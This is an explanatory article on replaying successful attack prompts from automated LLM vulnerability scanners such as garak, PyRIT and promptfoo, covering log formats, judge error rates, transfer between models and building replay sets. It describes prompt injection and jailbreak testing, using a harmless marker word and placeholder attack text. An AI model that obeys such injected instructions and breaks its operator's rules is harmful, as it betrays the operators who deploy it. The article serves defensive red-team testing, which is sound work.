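# Replaying the results of automated LLM vulnerability scanners as attack prompts

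## What does it mean to replay a vulnerability scanner's results?

A vulnerability scanner for large language models (LLMs) sends many attack prompts to a model or application, evaluates the responses and logs the results. Replaying those results means taking the prompts that succeeded in one scan and sending them again, unchanged, to the same system after it has been modified or to a different model. The idea of a scanner comes from network security. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare their tool to Nmap, which sends packets to the machines on a network and analyses the replies.

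Testers can choose from several open-source scanners. garak, which NVIDIA backs, checks a model against a library of ready-made attacks. *PyRIT*, from Microsoft's AI Red Team, combines a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a Python framework for building custom attacks. A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Promptfoo writes attacks to suit a description of the application under test, as its *Red team Configuration* explains. In March 2026, OpenAI announced plans to buy the company behind promptfoo, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). OpenAI and Promptfoo say work on the open-source version will continue.

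A replay takes the prompts that a scan recorded as successful and sends them again without changing their wording. A second scan sends the whole collection again, including the prompts that were unsuccessful, and its prompts may differ from those in the first scan. Promptfoo's main scan command, for instance, both writes the test cases and runs them.

### One scan, step by step

Suppose a shop runs a support chatbot. The operator has written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's messages. This one tells the model to answer questions about orders and never to print the word MARIGOLD. The operator chose this meaningless word as a marker so that a breach would be easy to see and would harm nobody.

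The scanner's attack generator supplies a prompt, shown here with a placeholder: "[attack text 17] Print the marker word." The scanner sends it to the target, which here is the whole chatbot, including the model, system prompt, settings and any input or output filters. A judge then checks the chatbot's answer, in this case by searching it for the marker word, MARIGOLD. The judge scores the attack as a success if the word appears and as a failure if it doesn't, for example when the chatbot replies that it can only help with orders. The scanner logs the prompt, answer and verdict, then moves on to attack text 18.

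Some of garak's own tests follow this pattern. garak calls its attack generators probes, and each probe tests for one kind of weakness. One probe tries to get the target to output the EICAR string, harmless text that antivirus programs treat as a virus so that people can test them. Another tells the model to drop its task and print a fixed sentence, and the judge checks the output for that sentence.

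String matching takes little compute, but it misses a lot. If the chatbot printed the marker word with a space between the letters, the search would find nothing. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case from a test of the tool on Gandalf, a game from the company Lakera in which a chatbot guards a password. In one exchange, the chatbot gave the password away letter by letter. A plain search would have missed it, but PyRIT's judge, itself a language model, recognised it.

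The tools use different names for these parts. garak's terms need the most care because its "generator" is the target, which generates responses, and not the source of the attacks.

| Part | garak | PyRIT | promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack generator | probes, plus "buffs" that alter the prompts | datasets and converters, which orchestrators combine into attacks | plugins and strategies |
| Target | generator | target | target or provider |
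| Judge | detector | scorer | grader |
| Log | report log and hit log | memory | local database |

Buffs and converters matter for replay because they can change the tester's prompt before it reaches the target, for example by lowercasing, paraphrasing or encoding it.

### What counts as a successful attack

The marker-word test is a prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override the instructions an operator gave an application. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect when it is in something the application reads, such as a web page or an uploaded document. According to the OECD's summary, the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), covers both kinds. A prompt injection can also be a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to produce material its developer trained it to refuse.

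Either kind is a failure only relative to a policy. Derczynski and colleagues argue that a model with no policy has no failure mode. For the shop's chatbot, printing MARIGOLD is a breach only because the operator banned it. Scanners also test for much more than attacks in the everyday sense. One "success" logged in the garak paper is a plain question about whether 7253 is prime, which the model got wrong.

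The same prompt can also produce different answers on different occasions. A language model computes a score $z_i$ for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the sampling temperature. When $T$ is near zero, the model picks the top-scoring token almost every time. As $T$ rises, it picks lower-scoring tokens more often, and two answers to the same prompt can diverge after a few words, so scanners often sample several answers, called generations, per prompt. Derczynski and colleagues print extracts from a garak run that sampled ten generations per prompt.

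A hit is a generation that the judge scored as a successful attack, even if the judge was mistaken. Scan reports are often worded from the defender's side, so when garak prints FAIL or promptfoo lists a "failed" test case, the target failed and the attack worked.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that the judge scored as successful, and it is hard to interpret unless we know what counts as one attack. Suppose the scanner sends 20 prompts to the shop's chatbot and collects ten generations for each, 200 in all. The judge finds 12 hits, all from the same three prompts. The ASR is 6% (12/200) if each generation counts as an attack, but 15% (3/20) if each prompt counts as one attack that succeeds when at least one of its ten generations is a hit. garak's printed totals count generations.

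The choice of judge can change the attack success rate (ASR) much more than that. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Attacks written in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, had a mean ASR of 96.0% when the judge matched keywords and 2.7% when the judge was a language model following scoring instructions. In a separate experiment, the team sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request at a temperature of 0.8. Keyword matching gave an ASR of 100%, and the model judge gave 50%.

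### Static attacks, adaptive attacks and where an attack came from

A static attack is one whose text its author fixed before testing the target. An adaptive attack either changes in response to the target's answers or is designed against the target's particular defence. Many of garak's probes are static, and Derczynski and colleagues concede that a set plan "can make an audit brittle". They therefore added an adaptive probe that uses GPT-2, a small language model, which they trained on conversations in which other models had produced toxic text. GPT-2 writes each message in reply to the target's last one. PyRIT's attack on Gandalf was also adaptive. GPT-4o acted as the attacker, kept a record of the conversation and refined its prompts, and it extracted the passwords for the first four of the game's ten levels.

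A replay is a static test, even when its prompts came from an adaptive attack, because the log contains the prompts that worked but not the process that would have found others had the chatbot answered differently. This limits what a low success rate can show about the target. The 2024 version of garak includes three slow probes that search for a jailbreak (GCG, AutoDAN and TAP), along with cached variants that are already static because they reuse the results of an earlier search.

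garak can also use the successful attacks in its hit logs to retrain its attack model, in the hope that conversations that broke one system will help break others. This is easy to confuse with replay, but the retrained model writes new prompts instead of resending the logged ones.

The source model is the model on which somebody found an attack or first recorded it as successful. The target is whatever receives the prompt now. In the original scan of the shop's chatbot, the two are the same. They differ once the shop moves to a new model or a tester sends the recorded prompt to another vendor's model. Researchers call it transfer when an attack found on one model succeeds on another. Transfer isn't guaranteed even between closely related models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another produced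 by a separate training run with the same data recipe.

### Three uses of replay

Testers replay attacks that once succeeded against a system to check whether a fixed weakness has returned in its current version. Software engineers call this a regression test. Suppose the shop's developers rewrite the system prompt and attack text 17 stops working. When they update the model a month later, they send attack text 17 again to see whether it works.

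Promptfoo's *Retry Strategy* describes an automated form of replay. The tool finds test cases that the same target, identified by its label, failed in the past. It then merges them with new ones, removes duplicates and keeps a set number. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a stricter form, a frozen suite that includes previously observed failures and runs again whenever the model version, prompt templates, retrieval ranking or underlying documents change. That suite covers factual errors and bias as well as security. The new answers are checked for broken rules, such as a weakened refusal or a new leak, and need not match the old ones word for word.

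Testers can also use replay to compare several models on the same prompts. They assemble a replay set, a collection of recorded attacks with the data needed to send and judge them, and send it to every model. The results show which model these particular prompts succeed against most often, according to the judge used.

PyRIT can retrieve stored prompts by label and send them to a new target, so it can be used for replay. Microsoft's *Resending Prompts Using Memory Labels Example* shows something looser, however. It selects prompts by label regardless of whether they succeeded, and the model had refused both of the prompts it resends. A converter also re-encodes the text before it reaches the new target.

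Some published scans allow such comparisons. garak's README compares an older GPT-3 variant with ChatGPT on a group of attacks that hide an instruction in a text encoding, and ChatGPT, the newer model, was much more susceptible. A more recent pair of results comes from the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public archive of flaws in AI systems, and concerns a garak probe that asks a model to repeat a word indefinitely. On the probe's main detector, AVID (2026) lists 36 passes out of 36 for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 and 35 out of 36 for Google's gemma-3n-E4B-it. Both models scored zero out of 36 on the secondary detector, so the two detectors give opposite impressions of both models. These comparisons use whole probes, including the attempts that failed, whereas a replay set would hold only prompts that had already worked on some model.

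Replay is also a way to screen a new model with relatively few model calls. An adaptive attack may need many calls to an attacking model, the target and a judge before it succeeds, whereas a stored single-message attack needs one call to the target and one verdict per generation. A tester can therefore start with the attacks that succeeded before, to see whether any of them work on the new model and where a fuller test should start.

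Microsoft's *Precomputing Turns for Attacks* describes a partial replay for Crescendo and TAP, which it rates among the most successful attacks available but also calls slow. The tester prepares the opening turns in advance, and the attack then runs live and adapts, so only the opening is a replay. The page recommends this method for testing a new model after an old one.

### garak's "Replay" probe is something else

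In 2024, Derczynski and colleagues listed the word-repetition probe in the two database entries under its confusing former name, "Replay". The probe tries to make the target model output its training data by having it repeat a word over and over. In some cases, the repetition breaks down and memorised text appears. Their paper also lists "Training Data Replay", a separate group of tests that check whether a model saw a given document in training by having it fill in missing words or continue a passage.

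garak's current documentation files the word-repetition probe under `divergence.Repeat` and keeps `replay.Repeat` as an alias. The document tests remain in a module named `leakreplay`, which garak describes as a "replay attack". In all of these the model replays its training data, and the prompts need never have succeeded against anything. A tester who searches garak for "replay" and runs what comes up will learn something about memorised text, but will not have sent a single prompt from the hit log.

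## What does a scanner record during a run?

garak writes three files for a scan: a full report, a hit log and an HTML summary. garak's *Reporting* describes the report as a log of the scan's progress and outcomes, and the hit log as the attempts that scored as successful. Both are JSONL files, in which each line is one JSON record, a set of named fields and their values. The hit log is the obvious starting point for a replay because it contains the prompts that worked. A tester should keep the full report too, since nobody can work out a success rate from the hit log alone.

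The HTML summary is for human readers. It grades each result from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) and compares it with the results of other models.

### The full report

Each record in the report has an `entry_type` field. A setup record contains the run's configuration, including the garak version, the name of the target model and the number of generations per prompt. NVIDIA's *Viewing Audit Job Results*, which covers garak scans on NVIDIA's own platform, includes an example. Attempt records contain the prompts and responses. Evaluation records contain the totals, and a digest record summarises the run.

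An attempt record also has a status, which is 0 if garak hasn't sent the prompt yet, 1 if the target has responded but garak hasn't evaluated the response, and 2 if both steps are complete. garak updates the report during the scan, as its *Reading the results* explains, so an interrupted scan can leave attempts without a verdict. NVIDIA's sample attempt has a status of 1, with five responses and an empty field for the detectors' scores, so it would be a mistake to count those responses as failed attacks.

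garak adds an evaluation record each time it finishes one pairing of a probe with a detector. For the shop's scan, in which 12 of 200 generations were hits, the record would show `total_evaluated` as 200 and `passed` as 188. If the detector can't score a response, garak counts it under `nones` and leaves it out of the total. With at least 30 results, the record also has a confidence interval for the attack success rate. It can include hit@k too, an estimate of how often at least one of *k* tries succeeds.

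Several detectors can score the same responses. In a 2023 sample run against GPT-2, one keyword detector passed all 20 responses and another flagged three of them. Adding the two results would give 40 evaluations of only 20 responses. The digest's table of attack techniques and attackers' aims pools counts in this way, so its totals are larger than the number of responses whenever more than one detector ran.

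The format also changes between versions. According to garak's *analyze*, the analysis scripts are meant for reports from the same version of garak, and a minor or major update may break compatibility with older files. It therefore helps to note which version wrote any report archived for later replay.

### One attempt, field by field

In garak, an attempt is one prompt and everything the target returned for it. Here is an invented record for attack text 17 from the shop's scan, cut to three generations. garak would put it on one line and nest the text inside message objects.

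```json
{
  "entry_type": "attempt",
  "uuid": "attempt-0017",
  "seq": 16,
  "status": 2,
  "probe_classname": "shop.MarkerWord",
  "probe_params": {},
  "targets": ["MARIGOLD"],
  "prompt": "[attack text 17] Print the marker word.",
  "outputs": [
    "I can only help with orders.",
    "MARIGOLD",
    "I can only help with orders."
  ],
  "detector_results": {"shop.MarkerSearch": [0.0, 1.0, 0.0]},
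  "notes": {},
  "goal": "print the marker word",
  "conversations": ["[history 1]", "[history 2]", "[history 3]"]
}
```

The `uuid` identifies the attempt, and `seq` gives its position in the probe's sequence, counting from zero, so the 17th attack text has a `seq` of 16. `probe_classname` names the probe, `probe_params` lists any settings that differ from its defaults, and `goal` describes the attack's purpose in ordinary words. `notes` is a free-form field for anything else the probe stores.

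The `targets` field contains strings for a detector to search for in the responses, here MARIGOLD. Despite its name, the field does not describe the target of the attack.

According to garak's *attempt*, `prompt` contains the processed prompt that garak sends to the model. If a buff has paraphrased or encoded the text, `prompt` contains the altered version, which is what a replay needs. The recorded prompt can still be specific to the model that was scanned. In NVIDIA's sample attempt, the attack text addresses the model under test by name, so a tester would need to change the name before sending it to another model.

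`outputs` has one entry per generation, and `detector_results` has one list of scores per detector, in the same order. The second score above belongs to the second response. Scores run from 0 to 1, and garak counts 0.5 or more as a hit by default. (garak's *Scan evaluation* puts the top of the range at 0.5, but that looks like a slip, since NVIDIA's sample hit has a score of 1.0.)

`conversations` contains a separate history for each generation. This makes little difference when the attack is a single message. In a longer attack, `prompt` contains only the first user message and `outputs` only the latest responses, so the messages in between are in `conversations`. Histories that share an opening can diverge after the target's first reply. A tester who copies only `prompt` will replay the opening message without the rest of the attack.

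### What the hit log leaves out

For the record above, garak would write one line to the hit log, because only the second generation was a hit. NVIDIA's sample line has 13 fields:

- `goal`, `prompt`, `output`, `trigger` and `score` describe the attack and its result.
- `generator`, `probe` and `detector` name the target, the attack generator and the judge.
- `run_id`, `attempt_id`, `attempt_seq` and `attempt_idx` connect the hit to its run, attempt and generation.
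- `generations_per_prompt` gives the number of responses that garak requested for each prompt.

The sample comes from an older version of garak. DefectDojo, a platform for tracking security flaws, has tested its garak parser against hit logs from version 0.15. DefectDojo lists eight of the same fields, with `trigger` now called `triggers`, and doesn't present the list as complete. garak has since reached a pre-release of 0.17.2, so testers should check a line from their own version before writing code that depends on the format.

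Neither description of the hit log includes `targets`, `notes`, `probe_params` or `conversations`. To get those, a tester has to look up the full record in garak's report by the attempt's identifier. The report also contains the setup record, the evaluation totals and every response that wasn't a hit.

The hit log omits unsuccessful attempts, so it lacks the denominator for the scan's success rate. The shop's 12 hits came from three prompts, with ten generations each. A tester with only the hit log could calculate that those three prompts succeeded in 12 of 30 generations, or 40%. But across all 20 prompts in the scan, the rate was 12 of 200, or 6%.

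A hit's sequence number gives only a minimum for the number of prompts in its probe. NVIDIA's sample hit is numbered 22, counting from zero, so its probe had at least 23 prompts, but the line doesn't show how many came after it. Even the 30 in the shop's calculation could be wrong, because some probes end conversations early and produce fewer generations than the tester requested.

Counting lines in the hit log can also mislead, because each line names one detector and a response that two detectors flag can appear twice. On NVIDIA's platform, the hit log exists only if the scan found something. If the file is missing, a tester needs the report to see whether the target withstood every attack or the scan stopped before evaluating any.

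A tester who has only the hit log can later raise the 0.5 threshold and drop the weaker hits, but can't lower it, because responses that scored below 0.5 are only in the report. The responses are also worth keeping to check the scores. In NVIDIA's sample hit, the detector gave the maximum score to a refusal.

### PyRIT's memory

PyRIT stores everything in a database, which can be SQLite or Azure SQL according to Microsoft's *Memory models*, and has no separate file of hits. A tester retrieves the successful attacks with a query. The unsuccessful ones stay in the same database, so the tester can still calculate a success rate, as long as the query for the total number of attacks covers the same scan.

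PyRIT's basic unit of record is the message piece. Microsoft's *Memory data types* explains that a message can have several pieces, such as an image and its caption, which share a position in the conversation. Each piece has a conversation identifier, a sequence number and a role, such as user, assistant or system, so PyRIT can reassemble the conversation in order. Each piece also has any labels the tester attached, such as the name of an operation.

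Every piece stores the prompt before any converters changed it (`original_value`), the prompt afterwards (`converted_value`), and a list of the converters. If PyRIT had encoded attack text 17 before sending it to the shop's chatbot, a faithful replay would need the converted text, while a tester checking whether the plain wording also works would start from the original. Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.memory.memory_models* shows that the database also stores a SHA-256 hash of each version, a short fingerprint for finding exact duplicates or checking that nobody has edited a prompt.

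PyRIT stores scores separately and links each one to the message piece it applies to. A score includes a value, a reason and a description of the scorer. PyRIT also records the result of each whole attack, with the goal, the number of turns, the last response and an outcome of success, failure or undetermined. The undetermined outcome is useful because an attack that the scorer couldn't decide on shouldn't count as a defence.

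PyRIT now records the target once per conversation, while older versions recorded it on every piece of the conversation. The record can include the model name and temperature, and PyRIT computes a hash from such settings, so changing the temperature changes the hash. The hash doesn't change when a vendor updates the model behind the same name, so two runs with matching hashes used the same recorded settings but may have used different versions of the model.

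A second, looser hash groups equivalent runs by ignoring operational details such as the target's web address. Suppose the shop runs two copies of its chatbot at different addresses and only one has an output filter. If the filter isn't among PyRIT's settings, this hash could be the same for both, so a replay log should also keep the stricter hash and the address.

### promptfoo's tests and results

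promptfoo separates the attacks from their results. Its generated tests go into a file, usually `redteam.yaml`, and the results go into a local database. Instructions that Promptfoo wrote for coding agents, reposted on a third-party site, show a command that runs the tests in an existing file and exports the results as JSON. The tests therefore survive as a readable file that a developer can store alongside the application's code.

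`redteam.yaml` doesn't always contain everything a replay needs. The same instructions warn that promptfoo may fail to find a local target script if it writes the tests to a different folder. The judge can also be a separate file, so an archive of `redteam.yaml` should include both the script and the judge.

An ordinary promptfoo evaluation starts from a configuration file. According to OpenAI's guide to moving evaluations from its Evals product to promptfoo, the file contains prompts, a provider (the target), test cases and assertions, which are the rules for judging the answers. After the run, the user can open the results in a local viewer. Promptfoo's *Command line* describes filters that select the tests that failed in an earlier evaluation, or only those that ended in an error. The distinction matters because an error such as a lost connection doesn't show whether the attack works.

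| | garak report | garak hit log | PyRIT | promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | JSONL file | JSONL file | SQLite or Azure SQL database | Test file and local results database |
| Attack text | As sent, after buffs | As sent, after buffs | Before and after converters | Generated test cases |
| Unsuccessful attacks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict | Score per detector and generation | Score for each hit | Score, reason and attack outcome | Pass, fail or error |
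| Target | Name and type in the setup record | Name | Identifier with settings, once per conversation | Provider in the configuration |

### What exports to DefectDojo and AVID discard

Security teams often move scan results into a shared system. DefectDojo, for example, imports garak's hit log and turns it into findings, which staff can assign and close like any other security flaw. Its garak parser merges hits with the same probe, target and detector into one finding and records the number of hits. If the shop's three successful prompts all came from one probe, DefectDojo would show one finding with 12 occurrences.

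DefectDojo's parser bases a finding's severity on the detector's score, then raises it one level for jailbreaks and prompt injections and lowers it one level for content problems such as toxicity. Many garak detectors give every hit the maximum score, so most findings end up near the top of the scale. A high severity in DefectDojo is therefore weak evidence that an attack is worth replaying first.

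DefectDojo also tries to recognise the same weakness across repeated scans by comparing the probe, the goal and the target's name. By design, it leaves out the prompt and response, which can vary between runs. That's sensible for a list of open problems. But suppose the shop fixes the weakness behind attack text 17, and a later scan succeeds with attack text 4 from the same probe. DefectDojo would treat this as the old finding, although a replay of attack text 17 would fail. The comparison also leaves out the detector, so a change of detector could go unnoticed.

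garak can also convert a report into the format of the AVID database. As garak's *report (AVID)* describes, the conversion extracts evaluations for each probe and an average pass percentage. The two AVID entries on the word-repetition probe, for instance, gave results out of 36. These totals include the attempts that failed, so they preserve the denominator that the hit log lacks. They don't identify which prompts succeeded, and a tester couldn't build a replay set from them.

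Both exports help teams track and share problems. Teams that plan to replay anything should also store the original files and add the run identifier to each finding, so that someone can trace it to the exact prompt.

### What a later replay needs that the log may lack

A stored prompt is only part of the original test. The shop's developers may want to send attack text 17 again in six months, and by then they will need to know what the chatbot was like on the day it failed. They should save the following alongside the log:

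- **Exact model version.** garak logs the name that the tester gave it. Many vendors let customers use a general name that points to whichever version is current, so the log may not identify the model that answered.
- **System prompt.** garak's default configuration has a placeholder: "You are an AI model and this is a system prompt". garak passes it to chat models where it can, unless a probe overrides it. The shop's real system prompt is inside the application, where garak never sees it.
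- **Sampling settings.** These include the temperature, the limit on response length and the random seed, if there was one. garak takes settings from the command line, several configuration files and the defaults in its own code, so a single configuration file may not show the values it used.
- **Filters.** An input or output filter may have its own version and threshold. PyRIT can mark a response as blocked, but that doesn't identify the rule that blocked it.
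- **Tool state.** If the chatbot looks up orders or reads web pages, its answer depends on what those sources contained. A log of the conversation may include what a tool returned, but a replay will query the tool again and may get something else.
- **Judge version.** For a string search, this means the search terms and threshold. For a language model acting as judge, it means the model, its settings and its scoring instructions.

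Even the full report can lack the values of some settings. The configuration in NVIDIA's example includes the system prompt and hit threshold in a list of garak's setting names, but shows no value for either. It has an empty field for the random seed and doesn't mention temperature.

The testing software itself can also affect a result. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a toolbox for research on attacks against language models. Its developers found and fixed bugs in how existing tools filtered tokens, generated responses in batches and applied chat templates, which arrange messages in the format a model expects. These fixes alone raised the measured attack success rate by up to 28%. A record of prompts and responses wouldn't normally include such details, so the shop should also save the versions of its testing software and the libraries it depends on, or better still, a copy of the whole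 test environment.

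## How are successful attacks selected for a replay set?

A scan's hits are only candidates for a replay set, because some are mistakes by the judge and others repeat the same attack with small changes. The tester first reads the completed attempts, applies the success threshold and groups the generations by prompt. The tester then judges the responses again, removes duplicates and groups variants of the same template. Finally, the tester attaches the configuration data and adds some failed prompts for comparison.

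### From log lines to candidate prompts

The tester starts with garak's full report and keeps only the entries with status 2, which have both a response and a verdict. According to its README, garak writes one entry for an attempt when the responses arrive and another after evaluating them, so a tester who reads every line could count an attempt twice.

The threshold for counting a response as a hit is 0.5 by default in garak. Changing it makes little difference to a string search that scores every response as 0 or 1. With a classifier that gives intermediate scores, a higher threshold lets in fewer false hits but misses more real ones. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) criticise published tests of prompt-injection detectors for tuning the threshold to each dataset and not disclosing the settings used. The same practices would make replay results unreliable, because a drop in the success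 rate could come from a new threshold even if the target hadn't changed.

The tester then groups the generations by prompt, using the attempt's identifier. The shop's 12 hits came from three prompts. If attack text 17 produced seven of them, attack text 9 four and attack text 12 one, an ungrouped set would contain attack text 17 seven times, and the replay would mostly measure that one prompt. The counts are still worth keeping because they show how reliably each prompt worked. In a longer attack, each successful conversation is a separate candidate.

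### Why a logged hit may not be a real success

Judges can miss a successful attack or flag a failed one. A judge's true positive rate is the share of successful attacks that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it flags.

Suppose a scan produces 1,000 responses, and 78 of them (7.8%) are real successes. The judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, so it flags about 70 of the real successes and about 46 of the other 922 responses. The log then has about 116 hits, and only about 60% of them are real.

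If $p$ is the share of responses that are real successes, $t$ is the true positive rate and $f$ is the false positive rate, then:

$$\text{share of hits that are real} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f} = \frac{0.078 \times 0.90}{0.078 \times 0.90 + 0.922 \times 0.05} \approx 0.60$$

The false positive rate is low, but attacks failed in nearly twelve times as many responses as they succeeded in. A tester who doesn't judge the hits again will fill the replay set with attacks that never worked. When those attacks fail in the replay, the target will appear to have improved.

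A second judge with the same error rates, applied only to the 116 hits, would keep about 63 real successes and two false ones, so about 96% of the remaining hits would be real. This assumes that the two judges make mistakes independently. If both search for the same refusal phrases, they will misjudge the same responses. Judging only the hits also can't recover the eight successes that the first judge missed, so the tester should check a sample of the supposed failures too.

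### The 2024 comparison of four scanners

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) measured how often scanners' judges were wrong. The researchers tested garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval (Meta's test suite, which concentrates on insecure code) on Llama 3, Command-R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. They labelled 1,045 responses by hand and compared the judges' verdicts with their own. They excluded responses with an ambiguous outcome, so the judges would probably do worse on an ordinary log.

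The paper reports a "margin of error" for each scanner, target and type of attack. The term here refers to the judge's errors against the hand labels rather than the usual sampling uncertainty, although the paper gives no formula. garak's highest margin was 26.4%, for attacks on Command-R that exploit a model's biases or its tendency to continue a text. garak reported only a 23% success rate for those attacks. According to Brokman and colleagues, the 26% margin corresponds to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. If that means the judge missed 37% of the successes, its true positive rate was about 63%.

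Some of the paper's smaller error margins look wrong. The team labelled 60 responses to garak's gradient-based attacks, which use a model's internal calculations to search for attack text. One mistake in 60 would be an error of 1.7%, but the paper reports margins of 0.05% to 0.2% for these attacks. These may be fractions printed with a percent sign, in which case the real range is 5% to 20%.

Brokman and colleagues rate PyRIT's judges as the most reliable, but if every margin below 1% is a misprinted fraction, Giskard has a lower simple average (11.2%) than PyRIT (12.3%). Both are still below garak's 15.1% and CyberSecEval's 15.8%. The paper's broader finding, that judges based on language models did better than fixed rules, therefore holds whether or not those margins are misprints.

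The errors are easy to understand. A Giskard rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, even when the target was offering to produce unethical content. A garak detector searched for a persona's name followed by a colon and missed a response without the colon. In one PyRIT test, the target gave both a refusal and a harmful answer. PyRIT's judge recognised the harmful part but treated any refusal as a failed attack.

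These results describe versions from late 2024, including garak 0.9, and shouldn't guide a choice between scanners today.

### What garak now publishes about its detectors

garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how the project tests its detectors on responses with known labels. The labels come from both people and language models. For each detector, garak calculates recall, which is the same as the true positive rate, and precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are real hits. It ranks detectors by F1, which combines the two:

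$$F_1 = 2 \times \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An F1 above 0.8 is rated "excellent", and 0.2 or below is "critical". The values on the page only illustrate the file format. The actual scores are in `detector_metrics_summary.json`, in garak's data folder. That file also has a field for recall on passes (responses without the failure). Subtracting this recall from 1 gives the false positive rate.

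An "excellent" detector can still produce a poor hit log. If garak tested the judge from the 60% example on a benchmark where half the responses were real successes, the judge would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92. In the scan, where only 7.8% of responses were successes, its precision was 60%. The two recall figures are therefore more useful than F1 for planning a replay, though judge errors can also differ between targets.

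garak hasn't evaluated every detector. It also warns that F1 may mean little for a detector that searches for one fixed marker, since a low score may only show that other kinds of success exist. When it has a detector's error rates, garak includes them in the confidence interval for the attack success rate. Otherwise it assumes that the detector is perfect, so a narrow interval can surround a badly wrong number.

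*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), also from Fujitsu, measures how often garak's default judges disagree with a language model, Grok-4.1, about the same responses. The researchers ran garak 0.13.2 against three models and collected about 23,000 responses in 25 attack categories. The judges disagreed on more than 5% of the responses in 22 categories, and on more than half in six of those.

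Erez and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 as a reference judge for those 22 categories. The table shows how often garak's defaults and Grok-4.1 agreed with GPT-5.2 in seven of the categories.

| Attack category | garak's default judges | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus and spam test strings | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Wrong answers to hard questions (Snowball) | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
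| Encoded instructions | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Divergence | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Support for false claims (Misleading) | 2.0% | 93.7% |

String matching does best when success means printing a particular string, such as the shop's marker word. The judges for misleading claims did worst in the table, and reversing all their verdicts would have raised agreement to 98%. The divergence category helps explain AVID's entries on the word-repetition probe, where the results from two detectors suggested opposite conclusions about the same model.

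These percentages measure agreement with GPT-5.2, which also makes mistakes. Erez and colleagues compared its labels for 200 responses with those of the paper's first author, and 93% matched. GPT-5.2 had four false negatives and ten false positives, some of which were responses that had only partly decoded a hidden instruction. Because only one person labeled the responses, the check doesn't show how often several people would agree.

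### Ways to judge the responses again

Before choosing a new judge, the tester must decide what it should look for. garak's older `MitigationBypass` detector searches for phrases that ChatGPT used when refusing requests, and counts a hit if it finds none. If the shop's chatbot answered an attack with its opening hours, this detector would record a success. A newer detector, `ModernBERTRefusal`, replaces the phrase list with a small classifier trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples, but it also checks only whether the target refused. Another garak detector asks a language model whether the response contains harmful content that achieves the attacker's goal, which is closer to what a replay set needs.

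An attack can succeed even when the model refuses. Suppose the only hit for attack text 12 was "I'm not allowed to print MARIGOLD." The operator's rule bans the word in any sentence, so the attack succeeded. The tester should base the success rule on the operator's policy and give the same rule to every judge, human or automated.

The next table compares the main options, using Erez and colleagues' results for the 22 categories. The last row shows how often GPT-5.2 agreed with the human labels.

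| Method | Extra cost | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| garak's default judges, mostly keyword and pattern rules | Little or none | 72% |
| One model: Phi-4, GPT-4o or Grok-4.1 | One call per response ($5.25 per scan for Grok-4.1) | 82%, 85% or 89% |
| Majority vote of those three models | Three calls per response | 88% |
| One person | Time, and exposure to harmful text | 93% on 200 responses |

The vote did slightly worse than Grok-4.1 alone because the two weaker judges could outvote it. Adding judges helps most when they have similar accuracy and make different mistakes. Some panels are larger, such as the five-judge panel in a study of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

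Testers also don't need to replace every garak judge. Erez and colleagues started with the categories where Grok-4.1 improved most on garak's defaults. The first few replacements raised overall agreement from 72% to 81.9% for $0.15 per scan. Agreement peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements, then fell slightly because garak's judges did better in the remaining categories. A tester building a replay set can spend even less by judging only the hits and a sample of the failures.

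Another option is to identify successful attacks with a small classifier. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares such classifiers with language-model judges, which cost more and take longer to run. It also warns that language-model judges can fail on attack patterns they haven't seen before, which is a particular concern for a replay set because the scanner may have found new ones.

A sensible plan for the shop would be to keep the string search for MARIGOLD, use a language model to look for disguised versions of the word, and have a person settle disagreements. The person should also check a random sample of cases where the judges agree, because they can make the same mistake.

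### Removing duplicates and grouping variants

The tester can easily find exact duplicates by comparing hashes of the text the scanner sent. Leaving them in gives the repeated attack extra weight and wastes model calls. The tester shouldn't tidy the text before hashing, because capital letters, spaces or unusual characters may be part of the attack. Two identical messages count as different attacks if they followed different conversations or system prompts.

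Near-duplicates need more care. Goehausen and Sousa group related prompts in two ways. They use an identifier for the parent prompt from which a variant came, and they look for texts with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.8 or more. This measure divides the number of items that two sets share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

We can group similar prompts by comparing their words. "[attack text 17] Print the marker word" has seven different words, and adding "now" makes eight. The two prompts share seven of the eight, so their similarity is 0.875 and they belong in the same group. For large collections, Goehausen and Sousa use MinHash, which estimates the overlap from short fingerprints of each text.

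Researchers have grouped prompts by text similarity to check whether near-copies in the training and test data make a detector look better than it is. The same grouping works for replay, but text similarity can't match a prompt with an encoded version of itself, since the two may have no words in common. To match those, the tester needs a record of the parent prompt, such as the original text that PyRIT stores alongside the converted text.

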